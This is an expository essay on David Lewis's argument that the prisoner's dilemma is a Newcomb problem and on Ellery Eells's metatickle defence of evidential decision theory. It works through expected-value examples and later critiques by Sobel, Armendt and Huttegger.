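# Eells's tickle defence and Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem

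## Lewis's argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle about rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses whether to take a small sum of money, knowing that a reliable predictor has already awarded or withheld a much larger sum based on a forecast of that choice.

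The argument matters most for evidential decision theory, which is roughly the view that you should do whatever you would be most glad to learn you were going to do. If Lewis is right, the theory implies that people in fairly ordinary situations should give up a sure gain because doing so would be a good sign about someone else's behaviour. Lewis and the philosopher Ellery Eells both thought people should not give up the gain, but Eells argued that evidential decision theory does not imply that they should.

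### The two puzzles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came up with the dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each leniency in return for a confession. The dilemma doesn't require a prison, and Lewis replaced the prison sentences with money.

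Call the players Ann and Ben. Each sits alone with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. To defect is to take the thousand. To cooperate is to leave it, in which case the other player receives a million dollars. (Lewis's own terms are "ratting" and "not ratting".) Ann wants as much money as she can get and has no other concern. Her winnings are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
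| **Ann cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Ann defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, Ann is a thousand dollars better off if she defects. Decision theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning that it is better whatever the state of the world, which here is Ben's choice. Ben's table is the same with the names exchanged. If both follow dominance and defect, they get a thousand dollars each, whereas they get a million each if both cooperate.

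The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and Nozick published it in 1969. Ann, this time without Ben, faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that she would leave the thousand. Her possible winnings are the four sums in the table above, with the predictor's forecast in place of Ben's choice.

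One-boxers point out that people who one-box nearly always get a million, while people who two-box nearly always get a thousand. Two-boxers reply that by the time Ann chooses, the million is either there or it isn't. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose that a friend of Ann's has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do well. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will advise her to take both. Ann therefore knows what a better-informed adviser would tell her, even without hearing the advice. The chapter answers the point about rich one-boxers by comparing them to business class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, though flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. Philosophers have debated the problem for over fifty years without reaching a consensus.

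### Two theories of rational choice

Dominance alone does not settle such questions. Consider a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Her mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while she compares her two acts, when she is more likely to pass if she studies. Everybody agrees that this is a mistake, but they disagree about what "more likely if she studies" has to mean for it to undermine a dominance argument.

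According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it means that the act is evidence for the state. Each act gets an expected value, which weights every possible outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act:

V(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state | act) × u(act and state)

Here u is the outcome's value to the agent, and P(state | act) is how confident she is of the state, supposing she does the act. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in 1965.

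According to causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of the act count. There are several versions. The one that Lewis gave in 1981 runs as follows, in the statement of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*:

U(act) = the sum, over all hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(act and K)

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The important difference from EDT is that P(K) is not conditional on the act. The agent uses her present opinion about how the world is arranged to judge how well each act would do.

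The two theories agree in the student's case, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help to cause. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is such an act. EDT favours it if the predictor is good enough, while CDT favours two-boxing however good the predictor is.

The same goes for Ann and Ben. The two causal hypotheses in her case are that Ben cooperates whatever she does and that he defects whatever she does. Let x be her probability for the first. Then the causal expected value of cooperating is 1,000,000x and that of defecting is 1,000,000x + 1,000, so defecting is better by 1,000 whatever the value of x.

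### From a predictor to a partner

Lewis cites Nozick and three others who had already noticed a connection between the puzzles. A year before Lewis's paper, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had also observed that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins gives each of them a Newcomb problem. But Lewis thought that calling the puzzles "related" understated the connection, and he tried to show that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem even when the players are only very imperfectly alike.

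He begins by boiling Ann's situation down to three conditions:

- (1) Ann may take a thousand dollars or leave it.
- (2) She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
- (3) She gets the million if and only if Ben leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares (1) and (2). In place of (3) it has:

- (3′) She gets the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that she will leave her thousand.

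So the whole question is whether the step from (3′) to (3) changes anything that matters. Lewis takes it in stages.

The first obstacle is timing. In the usual story the forecast comes before the choice, whereas Ben might choose at the same moment as Ann, or next week. Lewis replies that the early forecast has only one job, which is to make sure that Ann cannot influence it. Condition (2) already guarantees that. If Ann can have no effect on the forecast, it could just as well come during her choice or after it. (He adds that the English word "predict" allows for this: scientists credit a new theory with predicting phenomena that they have already observed.)

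Nor does anyone need to make a forecast. Imagine that a computer scans Ann and sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts money in boxes. Or imagine that the staff who fill the box follow the computer's output without any idea that it has to do with Ann's choice. It makes no difference to Ann whether some bystander looks at the output and forms a belief about her. What she needs to know is that her million depends on a process whose outcome *could* support such a belief. Lewis therefore weakens (3′) to:

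- (3″) She gets the million if and only if a certain potentially predictive process has the outcome that would warrant predicting that she leaves her thousand.

What sort of process might that be? The best example, Lewis thinks, is simulation. Make a replica of Ann, put the replica in a replica of her situation, and watch what happens. This gives a special case:

- (3‴) She gets the million if and only if her replica leaves the replica's thousand.

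For Lewis, a replica could be an atom-for-atom copy of Ann, a small working model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Even a replica that resembles Ann only somewhat in the respects that bear on her decision may have some predictive power. The easiest sort of replica to find is another person who faces the same choice, as Ben does. If Ben is the replica, (3‴) turns back into (3), the condition for the prisoner's dilemma.

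From (3′) to (3″) Lewis generalises, dropping features of Newcomb's story that he regards as inessential. From (3″) to (3) he picks out narrower and narrower instances of the general condition. These narrowing steps are hard to fault if Ben has any predictive power at all, since even a very ordinary instance still satisfies the condition. More depends on the generalisation, because it amounts to a claim about what is essential to Newcomb's problem. Anyone who thinks the predictor's special position is part of the puzzle will be less ready to accept it, and Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have both argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ in important ways.

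### How alike the partners must be

Lewis calculates that the predictive process has to be only slightly reliable for EDT and CDT to disagree. This replies to the obvious worry that Ben is just some other person, whereas Newcomb's predictor is almost never wrong.

Let p be Ann's probability that Ben cooperates given that she cooperates, and let q be her probability that Ben cooperates given that she defects. Write M for the value of the million and T for the value of the thousand, and assume that the thousand is worth the same to her with or without the million. Then, by the EDT formula:

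V(cooperate) = pM

V(defect) = q(M + T) + (1 − q)T = qM + T

Cooperating comes out ahead if and only if pM > qM + T. Subtract qM from both sides and divide by M, and the condition becomes:

p − q > T/M

The left-hand side is the *evidential dependence*, g, which is how much more likely Ben is to cooperate if Ann cooperates than if she defects. The right-hand side is the *stake ratio*, r, which is the small sure gain divided by the large prize. So EDT favours cooperating if and only if g exceeds r. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001. Lewis allows that it may be somewhat higher for someone who values each extra dollar less than the last.

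Lewis himself states the condition in terms of *average estimated reliability*. This is the average of Ann's probability that the process predicts her correctly given that she takes the thousand and her probability that it predicts her correctly given that she leaves it. When the process is Ben, predicting correctly means doing what Ann does. The first probability is 1 − q and the second is p, so the average is (1 + p − q)/2, or (1 + g)/2. This exceeds (1 + r)/2 exactly when g exceeds r. With Lewis's payoffs, the threshold is 0.5005, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

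Suppose, for instance, that Ann thinks Ben is 60% likely to do as she does, whichever act she chooses. That is not much of a resemblance. Then p is 0.6, q is 0.4, and:

V(cooperate) = 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000

V(defect) = 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000

EDT favours cooperating by 199,000. Even at a reliability of 0.501 it would favour cooperating, by 501,000 to 500,000.

Because only the average accuracy matters, Ben's choice need not be a good predictor of both of Ann's acts. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will cooperate with probability 0.90 if she does and 0.89 if she doesn't. If she defects, then, his choice has a 0.89 probability of mispredicting hers. But g is 0.01, ten times the stake ratio, so cooperating still has the higher expected payoff, 900,000 compared with 891,000 for defecting.

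The average reliability required depends heavily on the payoffs, however, and Lewis chose payoffs that put it barely above 0.5. If the prize for a partner's cooperation were two thousand dollars instead of a million, r would be 0.5 and the average reliability would have to exceed 0.75. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses a more traditional version, in which the prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight years. At 80% similarity, EDT favours silence, with an expected sentence of 2.4 years against 4 for confessing. But the break-even point is two-thirds. At 60%, which was more than enough with Lewis's payoffs, silence means an expected 3.8 years and confession only 3, so EDT and CDT both favour confessing.

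Lewis conceded this in a footnote. The partners may be too unlike each other, both may be apt to choose at random, or the payoffs may make r rather high. In any of these cases the average reliability can fall short of the threshold, and then defecting is rational on both theories. Lewis would still let us call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets conditions (1), (2) and (3″), but he grants that it is a "non-problem".

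### One disagreement, and an everyday one

Lewis holds that, above the threshold, philosophers have been conducting a single dispute under two names. Some people would one-box because those who leave the thousand probably get their million, and some would cooperate with a like-minded partner because those who cooperate probably have partners who cooperate. Lewis calls these "one opinion in two guises". Likewise, the two-boxer reasons that the million is there or not regardless of what she takes, and the defector reasons that her partner cooperates or not regardless of what she does. Whether the friend had seen inside the opaque box or seen Ben's choice, the friend would advise Ann to take the thousand. If this is right, nobody can consistently one-box for the usual reason and defect against a sufficiently similar partner, or two-box and cooperate.

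The partners can be alike without both being rational. Lawrence Davis had defended cooperation between partners who are alike because both are rational, and Lewis remarks that people can also be alike in being prone to the same kinds of irrationality. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, allows that the equivalence might hold for rational agents and fail for others.

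Lewis thinks Ann should defect, however similar she and Ben are and however certain she is that they will decide alike. This commits him to defecting even against an exact duplicate. CDT directly implies that she should defect, because the thousand-dollar advantage of defecting does not depend on x.

Lewis's use of the prisoner's dilemma mainly answers the many people who had declined to draw any lesson from Newcomb's problem on the grounds that it is science fiction and that our intuitions about what he calls "goofball cases" are not worth much. Prisoner's dilemmas, he says, are "deplorably common in real life". If some of them are Newcomb problems, we cannot set aside the conflict between EDT and CDT as a curiosity.

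Lewis argues this last step less fully than the rest of the paper. Prisoner's dilemmas could be common even if those with g greater than r are rare, and he doesn't estimate g or r for any actual case. He shows that a small g is enough when the stakes are lopsided, but this doesn't settle whether real people, given what they know about themselves, should have even a small g.

Still, the argument clearly threatens EDT. In *Causal decision theory*, the 1981 paper that contains his formula for CDT, Lewis charged that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". Ann cannot affect what Ben does. By cooperating, she only gives herself encouraging evidence about him, at a cost of a thousand dollars. This might seem a tolerable oddity in Newcomb's original story, but it seems much worse as standing advice for dealing with colleagues, competitors and neighbours who think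 as we do.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT is flawed and that it recommends managing the news irrationally. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, and note that some rival theories also favour one-boxing. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* argues instead that EDT goes wrong by managing the wrong kind of news, because it fails to set apart good news about what nature has already provided.

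A defender of EDT could also accept the result and cooperate, as Davis would. Eells wanted to keep EDT and still recommend defection. The 0.6 in Ann's calculation is a probability conditional on her act, and Eells argued that once she takes account of her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about Ben's choice.

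## Eells's defence: how self-knowledge is meant to remove the correlation

Eells and Lewis agreed that Ann should take the thousand, but they disagreed about whether philosophers had to replace EDT. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis granted that EDT is simpler but held that it "does not always give the right answers". Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), wanted to keep EDT.

Eells saw some value in EDT's simplicity. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, points out that EDT gives the same answer however one divides up the possible states, while many causal theories work only if one divides them up correctly. Eells appealed to what Ann knows about her own mind in the hope of keeping this advantage without having to recommend cooperation.

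### Tickles and metatickles

The usual example is a fictional case about smoking. Suppose that cigarettes are harmless, but that a certain gene causes lung cancer and also makes people enjoy smoking. The gene is a *common cause* of smoking and lung cancer, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. A woman who would enjoy a cigarette is deciding whether to have one. According to CDT, she should. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene.

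Now suppose that the gene works by producing a craving, and that she can feel whether she has it. If she does, she already has evidence that she has the gene. Among people with the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who resist, so she may as well smoke. The craving *screens off* the gene from the act, so once she knows about the craving, the act no longer changes the probability of the gene. Philosophers call an introspectible sign that does this a *tickle*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a more literal example, in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box.

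However, there may be no such feeling. Ann does not get a tingle when she sits across from someone who thinks as she does. A defence that relied on special sensations would cover only the stories that include one.

Eells therefore looked for a sign that any reflective agent would have. He proposed the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, including how strong they are. This knowledge, called the *metatickle*, does not require any particular sensation.

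### The argument

Eells published a version of the argument in a 1981 article, *Causality, Utility, and Decision*, and developed it in chapters 6 to 8 of the book. Its premises are roughly these:

- A common cause explains the correlation between the act and the state.
- The common cause leads a rational agent to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
- The agent believes that this is how the common cause works.
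- By the time she acts, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

Eells concludes that her act gives her no further evidence about the state, so that EDT agrees with dominance.

Eells's defence depends mainly on the claim that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires. A gene could in principle influence an act in another way, for instance by changing how a person gets from her beliefs and desires to a decision. Eells assumes that the agent rules this out. Khan reports that he thought she would regard the common cause's influence on her reasoning as insignificant compared with that of her training and whatever else had made her rational.

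The agent must also *believe* all this, because EDT uses her own probabilities. If the gene worked through her desires but she suspected otherwise, that fact would not help her.

Khan sets out the steps from the premises to the conclusion, and they carry over to Ann and Ben. Let A be the proposition that Ann cooperates, B that Ben cooperates, and C that the common cause is present. Let R be a full description of Ann's beliefs and desires. Since C can affect her act only through R:

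P(A | R and C) = P(A | R and not-C)

Ann knows R, so it has probability 1 for her and we can leave it out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

Her act has stopped being evidence about the common cause. To reach Ben's choice, we need to write out its probability in terms of C:

P(B | A) = P(B | A and C) × P(C | A) + P(B | A and not-C) × P(not-C | A)

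If C is the only source of the correlation, Ann's act makes no difference to the probability of Ben's once we hold C fixed. We can therefore delete A from the first factor in each product. The previous step lets us delete it from the second factor too, which leaves P(B). The same reasoning works for not-A, so the evidential dependence, g, is zero and cannot exceed Lewis's threshold, however lopsided the payoffs are.

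Ann need not discover whether C is present, and she may remain quite unsure. She has already learned from her beliefs and desires whatever she could have learned about C from her act.

Eells made the stronger claim that EDT agrees with CDT in general. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argued that it does not, even if we grant that the evidential dependence disappears. He imagines someone in a cinema who is nearly certain that the popcorn has sold out. She also believes that she is very suggestible, and that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when, and only when, there is popcorn. She therefore thinks that if she finds herself going for popcorn, there is almost certainly some left, so EDT at first recommends going. As she becomes more confident that she will go, she also becomes more confident that there is popcorn, and she may end up certain of both. Her act then gives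 her no further evidence, but EDT still recommends going, whereas CDT, applied to her original opinion, recommends staying in her seat.

Neither act dominates in Ann's case, since going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting dominates, so Sobel's objection doesn't apply to her case. Sobel still maintained in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) that ideal agents following the two theories would choose differently in some cases without a dominant act, and that they would hope for different things when the act was someone else's.

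### Ann and Ben as types

Eells framed the defence for common causes in general and gave Newcomb's paradox its own chapter. In *The Logic of Decision Defended* (1981), Richard Jeffrey wrote that a prisoner who knows his own decision knows "nearly as much" about the other's choice as he will know once he has acted. Jeffrey relied on the agent's knowledge of her preferences at the end of deliberation, not on a common cause. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) later set out Eells's version for a prisoner whose partner is like him, with the partner's choice as the state. The following example is a reconstruction along the same lines.

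Suppose people are of two equally common types, trusting and wary. Trusting people cooperate 80% of the time and wary people 20%. Ann knows that she and Ben are of the same type, but hasn't considered which. Given their type, their choices are independent.

If Ann cooperates, the probability that she is trusting rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Ben is trusting if and only if she is, so the probability that he cooperates is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she defects, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The difference, g, is 0.36, so EDT favours cooperating by a wide margin.

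Now let Ann look inward and find out which type she is:

| What Ann knows about herself | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 680,000 | 321,000 |
| She is trusting | 800,000 | 801,000 |
| She is wary | 200,000 | 201,000 |

Whatever she finds by introspection, defecting is better by exactly a thousand dollars. She would be delighted to find that she is trusting, because that raises her expected winnings by hundreds of thousands of dollars. But since she learns this by introspection, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and she can still gain the extra thousand by defecting.

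EDT favours cooperating before Ann knows her type, even though it will favour defecting whatever she learns. This is because an uninformed person's act is evidence about her type. Eells proposes that a rational person would not act while she was still uninformed.

### Why would a trusting person ever defect?

The example depends on Ann's group cooperating 80% of the time, which fits badly with Eells's picture of a rational agent. Ann knows that she is trusting, and EDT now tells her to defect. If she follows EDT and knows that she does, she should be sure that she will defect. Why, then, would most members of her group cooperate while others defect?

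Perhaps "trusting" is only a rough label, and trusting people differ in ways that affect their choices. Since Ann and Ben care only about money, these would have to be differences in belief, such as how closely each expects the other to resemble them. Ann would then need to know these finer details, as well as the fact that she is trusting, to have the self-knowledge that Eells had in mind. But if she is fully rational, the details settle what she does, so one of her two acts has a probability of zero.

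This causes a technical problem. Eells calculates P(O | A), the probability of an outcome given an act, as P(O and A) divided by P(A). If Ann is certain not to cooperate, her probability of cooperating is zero, and the formula divides by zero. EDT would then leave the value of cooperating undefined, so it could not rank cooperating below defecting.

People of the same type might also vary by chance, as if each tossed a weighted coin. Then both of Ann's acts keep a positive probability, and if her coin is independent of Ben's, the table is correct. The common cause can still work entirely through beliefs and desires, as Eells requires. But Ann's beliefs and desires no longer determine her choice, so she is not quite the rational agent the defence describes. The example illustrates screening off well, but the people in it do not reliably do what they have most reason to do.

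A third way to avoid the problem is to suppose that Ann knows what she believes and wants but has not yet worked out which act this favours. Neither act then has a probability of zero, but her choice is evidence of how her reasoning came out. If Ben starts from similar beliefs and reasons in a similar way, it is also evidence of how his came out. Knowing her beliefs and desires is therefore not enough to remove the correlation between her choice and Ben's. She would also have to know the result of her deliberation, and then the problem of zero probabilities returns.

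In 1984 Eells wrote that the probability of an act at the moment of choice would be very close to one or to zero, so Ann would not be absolutely certain what she will do. That keeps the conditional probabilities defined, but we still need to know what Ann should think if she does the unlikely thing. She might blame her hand for slipping, or she might suspect that she is more trusting than she had realised, in which case cooperating would again be good news about Ben. The four premises do not settle this. Huttegger makes a related complaint that the basic argument leaves unclear whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are those the agent starts with or those she acquires while deliberating.

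### How well must Ann know herself?

In his 1981 reply to the defence, Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also be able to advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person "may very well be in a moderate Newcomb problem", either because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she cannot quite tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before she acts.

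The concession narrows Lewis's 1979 claim. EDT and CDT would recommend the same choice in prisoner's dilemmas between fully rational, self-knowing people. This may not have troubled him much, since he had wanted examples from real life, and few real people are like that.

The two-type example suggests that Lewis's point about the strength of beliefs and desires is serious. Suppose introspection leaves Ann 99% sure that she is trusting. Her act is now much weaker evidence, but g is still about 0.022, more than twenty times the stake ratio. Under EDT, cooperating has an expected value of about 798,500 and defecting about 777,700. At 99.9%, EDT still favours cooperating. With these numbers, Ann has to be about 99.96% sure of her type before it favours defecting. Because the payoffs are so lopsided, Lewis needed only a very slight resemblance between the partners, and for the same reason a very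 slight doubt about one's own type is enough to bring the problem back.

Huttegger defends Eells by arguing that if we are comparing EDT and CDT as guides, we should compare the best version of each. He treats whether actual people can follow either as a separate question. To follow any decision theory, an agent needs access to the beliefs and desires that go into its calculations. CDT is not easy to follow either, since it requires people to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which less than ideal agents may get wrong.

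This last comparison seems weaker than the rest. A causal decision theorist with mistaken causal beliefs may well choose badly, but Ann has no such mistaken beliefs. She knows for certain that she cannot affect Ben, which is enough for CDT to recommend defecting. EDT could still recommend cooperating, because she is slightly unsure of her own mind. So a partly rational Ann does better with CDT, at least by the standard that Eells and Lewis share.

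Eells had some sympathy for Lewis's view. Sobel quotes a 1985 paper in which Eells calls it "desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents". Early in his book, Eells also says that Bayesian decision theory applies to the ignorant and inexperienced as much as to the expert. He was thinking there of ignorance about the world, and his example is a dinner guest who must choose between red and white wine without knowing whether the hosts will serve beef or chicken. A defender of EDT could say that ignorance of one's own beliefs is different, because the theory starts from those beliefs. But the guest can choose sensibly without being 99.96% sure how much she likes beef.

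Huttegger also argues that self-knowledge is less demanding than it sounds. He draws on Robert Stalnaker's remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. Ann might therefore take account of her own attitudes without being able to put them into words. This makes it easier to believe that ordinary people have metatickles, but it doesn't show that those metatickles are as precise as Lewis's payoffs require.

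Lewis's other kind of partly rational agent, who is influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, is harder to accommodate. Huttegger agrees that suspecting you are such an agent need not be irrational. You might think, for instance, that Newcomb's predictor understands how you make decisions better than you do. In that case the metatickle may fail to screen off the million from your choice, and EDT may recommend one-boxing. Huttegger calls this a failure to act "with integrity", which means acting purely on one's beliefs, one's desires and the decision rule one endorses. He therefore limits his reconciliation of EDT and CDT, holding that they conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

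Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also criticised the defence, in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden reprinted the article in their 1985 anthology on the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, where Jackson added a postscript about the metatickle version and Eells contributed a reply.

### Doing without the fork

In the two-type example, Ann's and Ben's choices were independent given their type. The derivation above relied on the same kind of independence to delete A from P(B | A and C). A common cause forms a *conjunctive fork* with its effects if it makes each effect more likely and the effects are independent of each other both when the cause is present and when it is absent.

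A common cause can leave the players' choices correlated even when Ann knows her own type. Suppose that trusting people still cooperate 80% of the time, but that two trusting partners tend to make the same choice. In 70% of such pairs both cooperate, in 10% only Ann does, in 10% only Ben does, and in the remaining 10% neither does. Ann knows that she is trusting. If she cooperates, the probability that Ben does too is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If she defects, it is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. EDT then values cooperating at 875,000 and defecting at 501,000.

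Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, acknowledged that Eells's 1982 defence had assumed a conjunctive fork, and offered a new version that does not. It rests on assumptions about rational deliberation rather than about how causes work. As Armendt summarises the position, a rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows this and is aware enough of all three. If these assumptions hold, she learns nothing new about Ben from her choice, whatever the structure of the causes behind it.

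So the partners in the matching pairs must have something in common besides their type. If this common factor is another belief or a habit of reasoning, a sufficiently self-aware Ann can take it into account before she chooses. If it has nothing to do with her beliefs, desires or deliberation, it doesn't influence her choice.

Eells and Sober considered these assumptions weak enough to give EDT a strong justification. Armendt doubted that either the claim about what determines a rational agent's choices or the claim about her self-awareness is an obvious principle of practical rationality. The new version keeps the demand for self-knowledge that Lewis had objected to and extends it to the agent's deliberation. The new version also applies, in the first instance, only to what Ann *chooses*. Ben's million depends on what she does, and people do not always do what they have chosen. If whatever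 makes Ann slip would probably make Ben slip in the same direction, her act could be evidence about his even though her choice is not.

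## Correlated slips and the course of deliberation

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a prisoner's dilemma in which the partners' slips are correlated, and Jeffrey described it in the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. Ann has all the self-knowledge that Eells requires, but she and Ben may still slip.

### Slipping together

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that Ann and Ben have both settled on defecting. Each of them slips 1% of the time and cooperates by accident. If one slips, there is an even chance that the other does too. The probabilities are then:

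| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Ann defects** | 0.5% | 98.5% |

If Ann cooperates, the probability that Ben does too is one half, so the evidential expected value of cooperating is 500,000. If she defects, the probability that Ben cooperates is 0.005/0.99, or about 0.005, so the evidential expected value of defecting is about 6,050. EDT therefore favours cooperating, although Ann is almost certain that both of them will defect.

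More introspection won't help her. As Armendt points out, she doesn't think her slips depend on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, so knowing all about these cannot screen off Ben's act from hers.

Making slips rare doesn't help either, because EDT evaluates cooperating by what it would indicate, however unlikely it is. If each of them slipped once in a million times, and there were still an even chance that when one slipped the other did too, cooperating would still be worth 500,000 and defecting hardly more than 1,000.

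The example was a particular worry for Jeffrey because he had proposed that people should choose *ratifiable* acts, meaning acts that still look best on the supposition that one has finally decided on them. This works well if the players' slips are unrelated. Supposing that Ann has decided to defect, learning that she cooperated after all would give her evidence only of her own slip, so defecting would still look better. In van Fraassen's version, learning this would suggest that Ben had slipped too. Defecting is then not ratifiable, but cooperating is. Sobel reports that Jeffrey had trusted ratifiability in 1981 but by 1983 no longer thought it solved every such problem.

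Sobel doubted that the example was very plausible. A stroke might stop a prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make him confess after deciding not to, but he would hardly expect either to happen to him if and only if it happened to the other prisoner. He also couldn't count a change of mind as a slip. Sobel added that the implausibility didn't matter much, since a counterexample only has to be possible.

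With Lewis's payoffs, the correlation can also be much weaker than the one Sobel had in mind. If each partner slips 1% of the time, EDT favours cooperating if Ben's chance of slipping rises to at least 1.1% when Ann slips. Ordinary uncertainty about shared equipment could produce this correlation. Suppose they register their choices on machines of the same make, and Ann thinks the buttons are equally likely to be clear, so that nobody slips, or confusing, so that people slip 2% of the time. If she slips, she can infer that the buttons are confusing and that Ben has a 2% chance of slipping. In this example, cooperating has an expected value of 20,000 and defecting about 10,900.

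A defender of EDT might reply that Ann should compare her choices, not her acts. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, quotes Jeffrey's requirement that an act be "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Someone who might slip doesn't quite have that power over her acts, but she may have it over her choices. Suppose that Ben has a 1% chance of cooperating whatever Ann chooses, and that she would carry out either choice 99% of the time. Choosing to defect is then worth 10,990 and choosing to cooperate 10,010, so EDT recommends choosing to defect, as Eells wanted.

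This seems to be a good reply if self-knowledge removes the correlation between the partners' choices. But it requires EDT to distinguish choices from acts, and Sobel noted that Jeffrey's ratifiability had already added decisions to the theory as a new basic notion. Eells and Sober instead continued to evaluate acts and restricted what a rational agent could believe about her slips.

### Symmetric fallibility

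Armendt states a natural version of the restriction, which he calls *symmetric fallibility*. Let R again be the full description of Ann's beliefs and desires. The condition for the state in which Ben cooperates is:

P(Ann chooses to defect but cooperates | R and Ben cooperates) = P(Ann chooses to cooperate but defects | R and Ben cooperates)

The same must hold with "Ben defects" in place of "Ben cooperates". Armendt proves that if Ann's choice is no evidence about Ben and her slips are symmetric in this way, then her act is no evidence about him either.

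In the first example, the left-hand side is one half. The right-hand side is zero, because Ann is sure to choose to defect. However, the condition is stronger than it needs to be, since it would fail for the same reason even if the partners' slips were unrelated and did no harm. Armendt also gives a condition that EDT does need. The probability that Ann slips into cooperating, minus the probability that she slips into defecting, must be the same whatever Ben does. In the example, this difference is 50% if Ben cooperates and about 0.5% if he defects.

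Why should a rational person believe that her slips meet such a condition? Eells and Sober had their own version, on which the direction of a slip is random with respect to the outcome. In passages that Armendt quotes, they argue that an agent should apply standards of rational decision only to problems suited to those standards. This excludes any problem in which she believes that her act will be made to fit the correlation however she deliberates. If slips enforce the correlation only some of the time, CDT may give better answers than EDT. But Eells and Sober thought this "poses little threat to EDT", because CDT does better only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be applying those standards.

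Armendt accepts the point about the extreme case, in which the agent can end up doing only one thing. But slips can be asymmetric without being nearly that common. He doubts that the suitability of decision theory comes in degrees in the way Eells and Sober imagine. Even if it does, he argues, EDT still goes wrong in problems that suit decision theory to a considerable degree.

Armendt's reply is convincing, and the numbers strengthen it. Ann does what she chooses 99% of the time, so it makes sense for her to deliberate. EDT's mistake also does not shrink as her choices become more effective. When the chance of a slip falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the advantage EDT assigns to cooperating grows from about 494,000 to about 499,000.

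In Armendt's stranger example, the interference affects the choice itself. Someone believes that space aliens influence a random 1% of his choices, in ways he can't detect beforehand. He therefore can't be sure that any choice comes only from his beliefs, desires and deliberation, even when it does. Armendt thinks it would be absurd to conclude that decision theory has no advice for this person.

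### Exact duplicates

Suppose that Ben is an exact duplicate of Ann in an exact duplicate of her room, and that whatever happens in one room happens in the other. If Ann's self-knowledge leaves both acts possible, whatever determines her act, whether a last thought or a twitch of the hand, determines Ben's in the same way. The evidential dependence, g, is therefore 1, and EDT assigns a value of a million to cooperating and a thousand to defecting.

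If Ann's self-knowledge instead rules out cooperating, the problem of zero probabilities returns, and EDT leaves the value of cooperating undefined. Eells needs a state of mind in which both acts are possible and Ann's act gives her no evidence about Ben's, but there is no such state if Ben is her exact duplicate.

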